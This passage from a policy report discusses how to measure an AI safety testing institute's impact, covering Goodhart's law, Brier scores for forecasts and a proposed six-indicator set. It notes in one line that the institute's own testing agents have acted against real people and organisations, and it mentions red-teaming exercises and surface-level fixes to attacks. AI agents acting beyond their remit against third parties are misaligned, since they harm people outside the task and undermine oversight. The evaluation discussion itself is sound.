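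The number of decisions that cite the institute has a similar problem, because a minister can cite a finding in support of a decision already made. Narayan's statement to the Commons in September 2026 set out the institute's finding on the growth of cyber abilities along with the government's response, but a reader can't tell how the response would have differed without the finding. For a better record, an official could write down what the department intended to do before the test, then read the results and note whether the plan had changed. This would take a few minutes and provide evidence that nobody can recover later from speeches. Officials might still overstate the institute's influence, so an auditor should compare some of the notes with what the department did next.

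### When an indicator becomes a target

Once managers reward people for raising a number, the number usually becomes a worse measure of what the managers wanted. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose a team has 200 working days, and that finding a trivial flaw takes one day and finding a serious one takes 40. These numbers are also invented. Without a target, the team looks only for serious flaws and finds five. Then a minister sets a target of 100 flaws. To meet it, the team can look for at most two serious ones, which take 80 days, and must spend the remaining 120 days on trivial ones. It reports 122 flaws and beats the target, but the public loses three important findings, even though nobody has lied or been lazy.

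A single total of the UK institute's findings would have the same fault. The Gray Swan exercise yielded 62,000 vulnerabilities, so doubling the institute's dozens of biological findings would barely change the total. Another large contest would raise it far more, whatever the effect on safety.

Other targets would distort the work in less obvious ways. An institute that had to get 90% of its recommendations adopted could ask for changes the developer already planned and leave out expensive ones. A developer under pressure to repair flaws within two days might block the exact wording of an attack instead of redesigning the safeguard. A target for the share of releases tested would encourage short tests of many models and discourage the months of repeated attacks that gave the best evidence of lasting repairs.

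Weighting flaws by severity reduces the problem if someone outside the testing team sets the weights before the work starts. It also helps not to use the numbers in decisions about pay and budgets. According to the UK government's guidance, the two main reasons to evaluate are learning and accountability, which can be difficult to balance. Staff have little reason to distort a number they use to find out which tests work, but much more if next year's funding depends on it.

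### Scoring predictions

An institute that aims to minimise surprise should be able to predict which capabilities AI models will soon have. Because the predictions are its own work, they are easier to credit to the institute than a repair is.

Suppose an institute forecasts the probability of three events: that a model will pass a certain cyber test by June, that an open-weight model will match it by September, and that a developer will report a certain kind of accident by December. Only the first happens. To score each forecast, an evaluator subtracts 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result.

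| Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | Did not happen | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | Did not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The mean squared error, also known as the Brier score, is

(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.16

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the institute did better than an uninformed guess. Most of its error came from the third forecast. If that event had happened, the score would have been about 0.10. Because one outcome can change the score this much, three forecasts are far too few to judge any forecaster.

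This scoring method rewards honesty. If the institute believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, its expected squared error is 0.24. If it claims to be certain the event will happen, its expected error is 0.40, because it would be completely wrong four times in ten.

An institute could score close to 0 by choosing easy questions, such as whether developers will release new models next year. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions, and the institute's score is most informative when compared with those of other forecasters who answered the same ones. If a public forecasting site does as well, the government could get equally good predictions without paying the institute for them.

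The forecasting questions should mostly concern what models can do, and less often the harm that follows, because a good warning can help prevent the harm it predicts. If an institute predicts a wave of attacks and hospitals improve their defences in time, the attacks fail and the forecast scores badly.

Few of the UK institute's public statements are precise enough to score for accuracy. Its February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber abilities were doubling was precise, and new models soon exceeded it. De Zoete admitted that the institute had expected its hardest cyber test to last much longer, but without a date and a probability published beforehand, nobody can say how far off that expectation was. The directors' warning to the prime minister that abilities "could advance faster" than oversight is impossible to score, because it would be true whatever happened. Accurate forecasts also reduce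 risk only if somebody acts on them, so this indicator can't replace the record of decisions.

### A short set for a testing body

Long lists of indicators take up testers' time and let an institute pick the flattering ones. The government's guidance suggests organising an evaluation around six or seven main questions. For a body like the UK institute, six indicators would cover the chain from access to decisions:

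- the share of major releases it tested before launch, from a list that an outsider draws up, with the typical number of days it had full access
- the share of serious flaws still open at launch, or 30 days after the institute reported them if the product was already on sale, counting a repair only if it survives a retest
- the share of serious flaws that the developer had not already found
- the number of decisions that officials changed after reading a finding, based on notes they made beforehand
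- the accuracy of its predictions, compared with outside forecasters' answers to the same questions
- the number of accidents and false alarms that its testing caused

Nobody seems to have proposed the last indicator, but under official guidance, evaluators should look for unintended effects, and the institute's own agents have already acted against real people and organisations. The institute could publish all six indicators as yearly totals without naming a developer or describing a flaw. Auditors would need to see the records behind the second and third, because the institute and the developers both benefit from a good result.

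Collecting this information would cost little. Lane cites an American task force that wanted $5 million a year for outside evaluation of a proposed national AI research facility with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is a little over 1% of the total, and the same share of the UK institute's £66 million would be about £760,000 a year. The work should start soon, since nobody can later record what an official planned to do before reading a report. DSIT's evaluation strategy commits it to building evaluation into every part of its work, but the institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which would have to take this on.

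### What would change for a regulator or a research funder

A regulator such as the EU AI Office can demand access and repairs, so the share of releases it tested would mainly show whether it used its powers. If Britain creates a regulator, the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in the country's arrangements suggest it could also report how many developers supplied evidence of safety before release, how many serious incidents they reported on time, and how long it took to restrict a dangerous model. The number of fines would be a bad indicator, because there might be none when every company obeys the law or when the regulator never checks. A regulator can also do harm by blocking safe products, so its indicators should include the cost of compliance and the share of its decisions that courts overturn. It would have less need for a forecast score.

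Most of the indicators about access and repairs would not apply to a body that mainly funds research, as Canada's institute does. Citations are the usual substitute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tracks how often other researchers cite British papers, adjusting for each paper's field and age, and found that they were cited 54% more than the world average. But that figure, published in a July 2026 report, was for 2022, before the first institutes existed. A funder of AI safety research would learn more, and sooner, by asking whether testers or developers had used a method it paid for and whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

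A funder also has a comparison group that a testing body lacks, the applicants it turns down. If it ranks proposals by score, evaluators can compare the projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in what they achieve would probably be due to the money. If most of the rejected teams found funding elsewhere and did the same work, the grants changed little, however many papers the funded teams produced.
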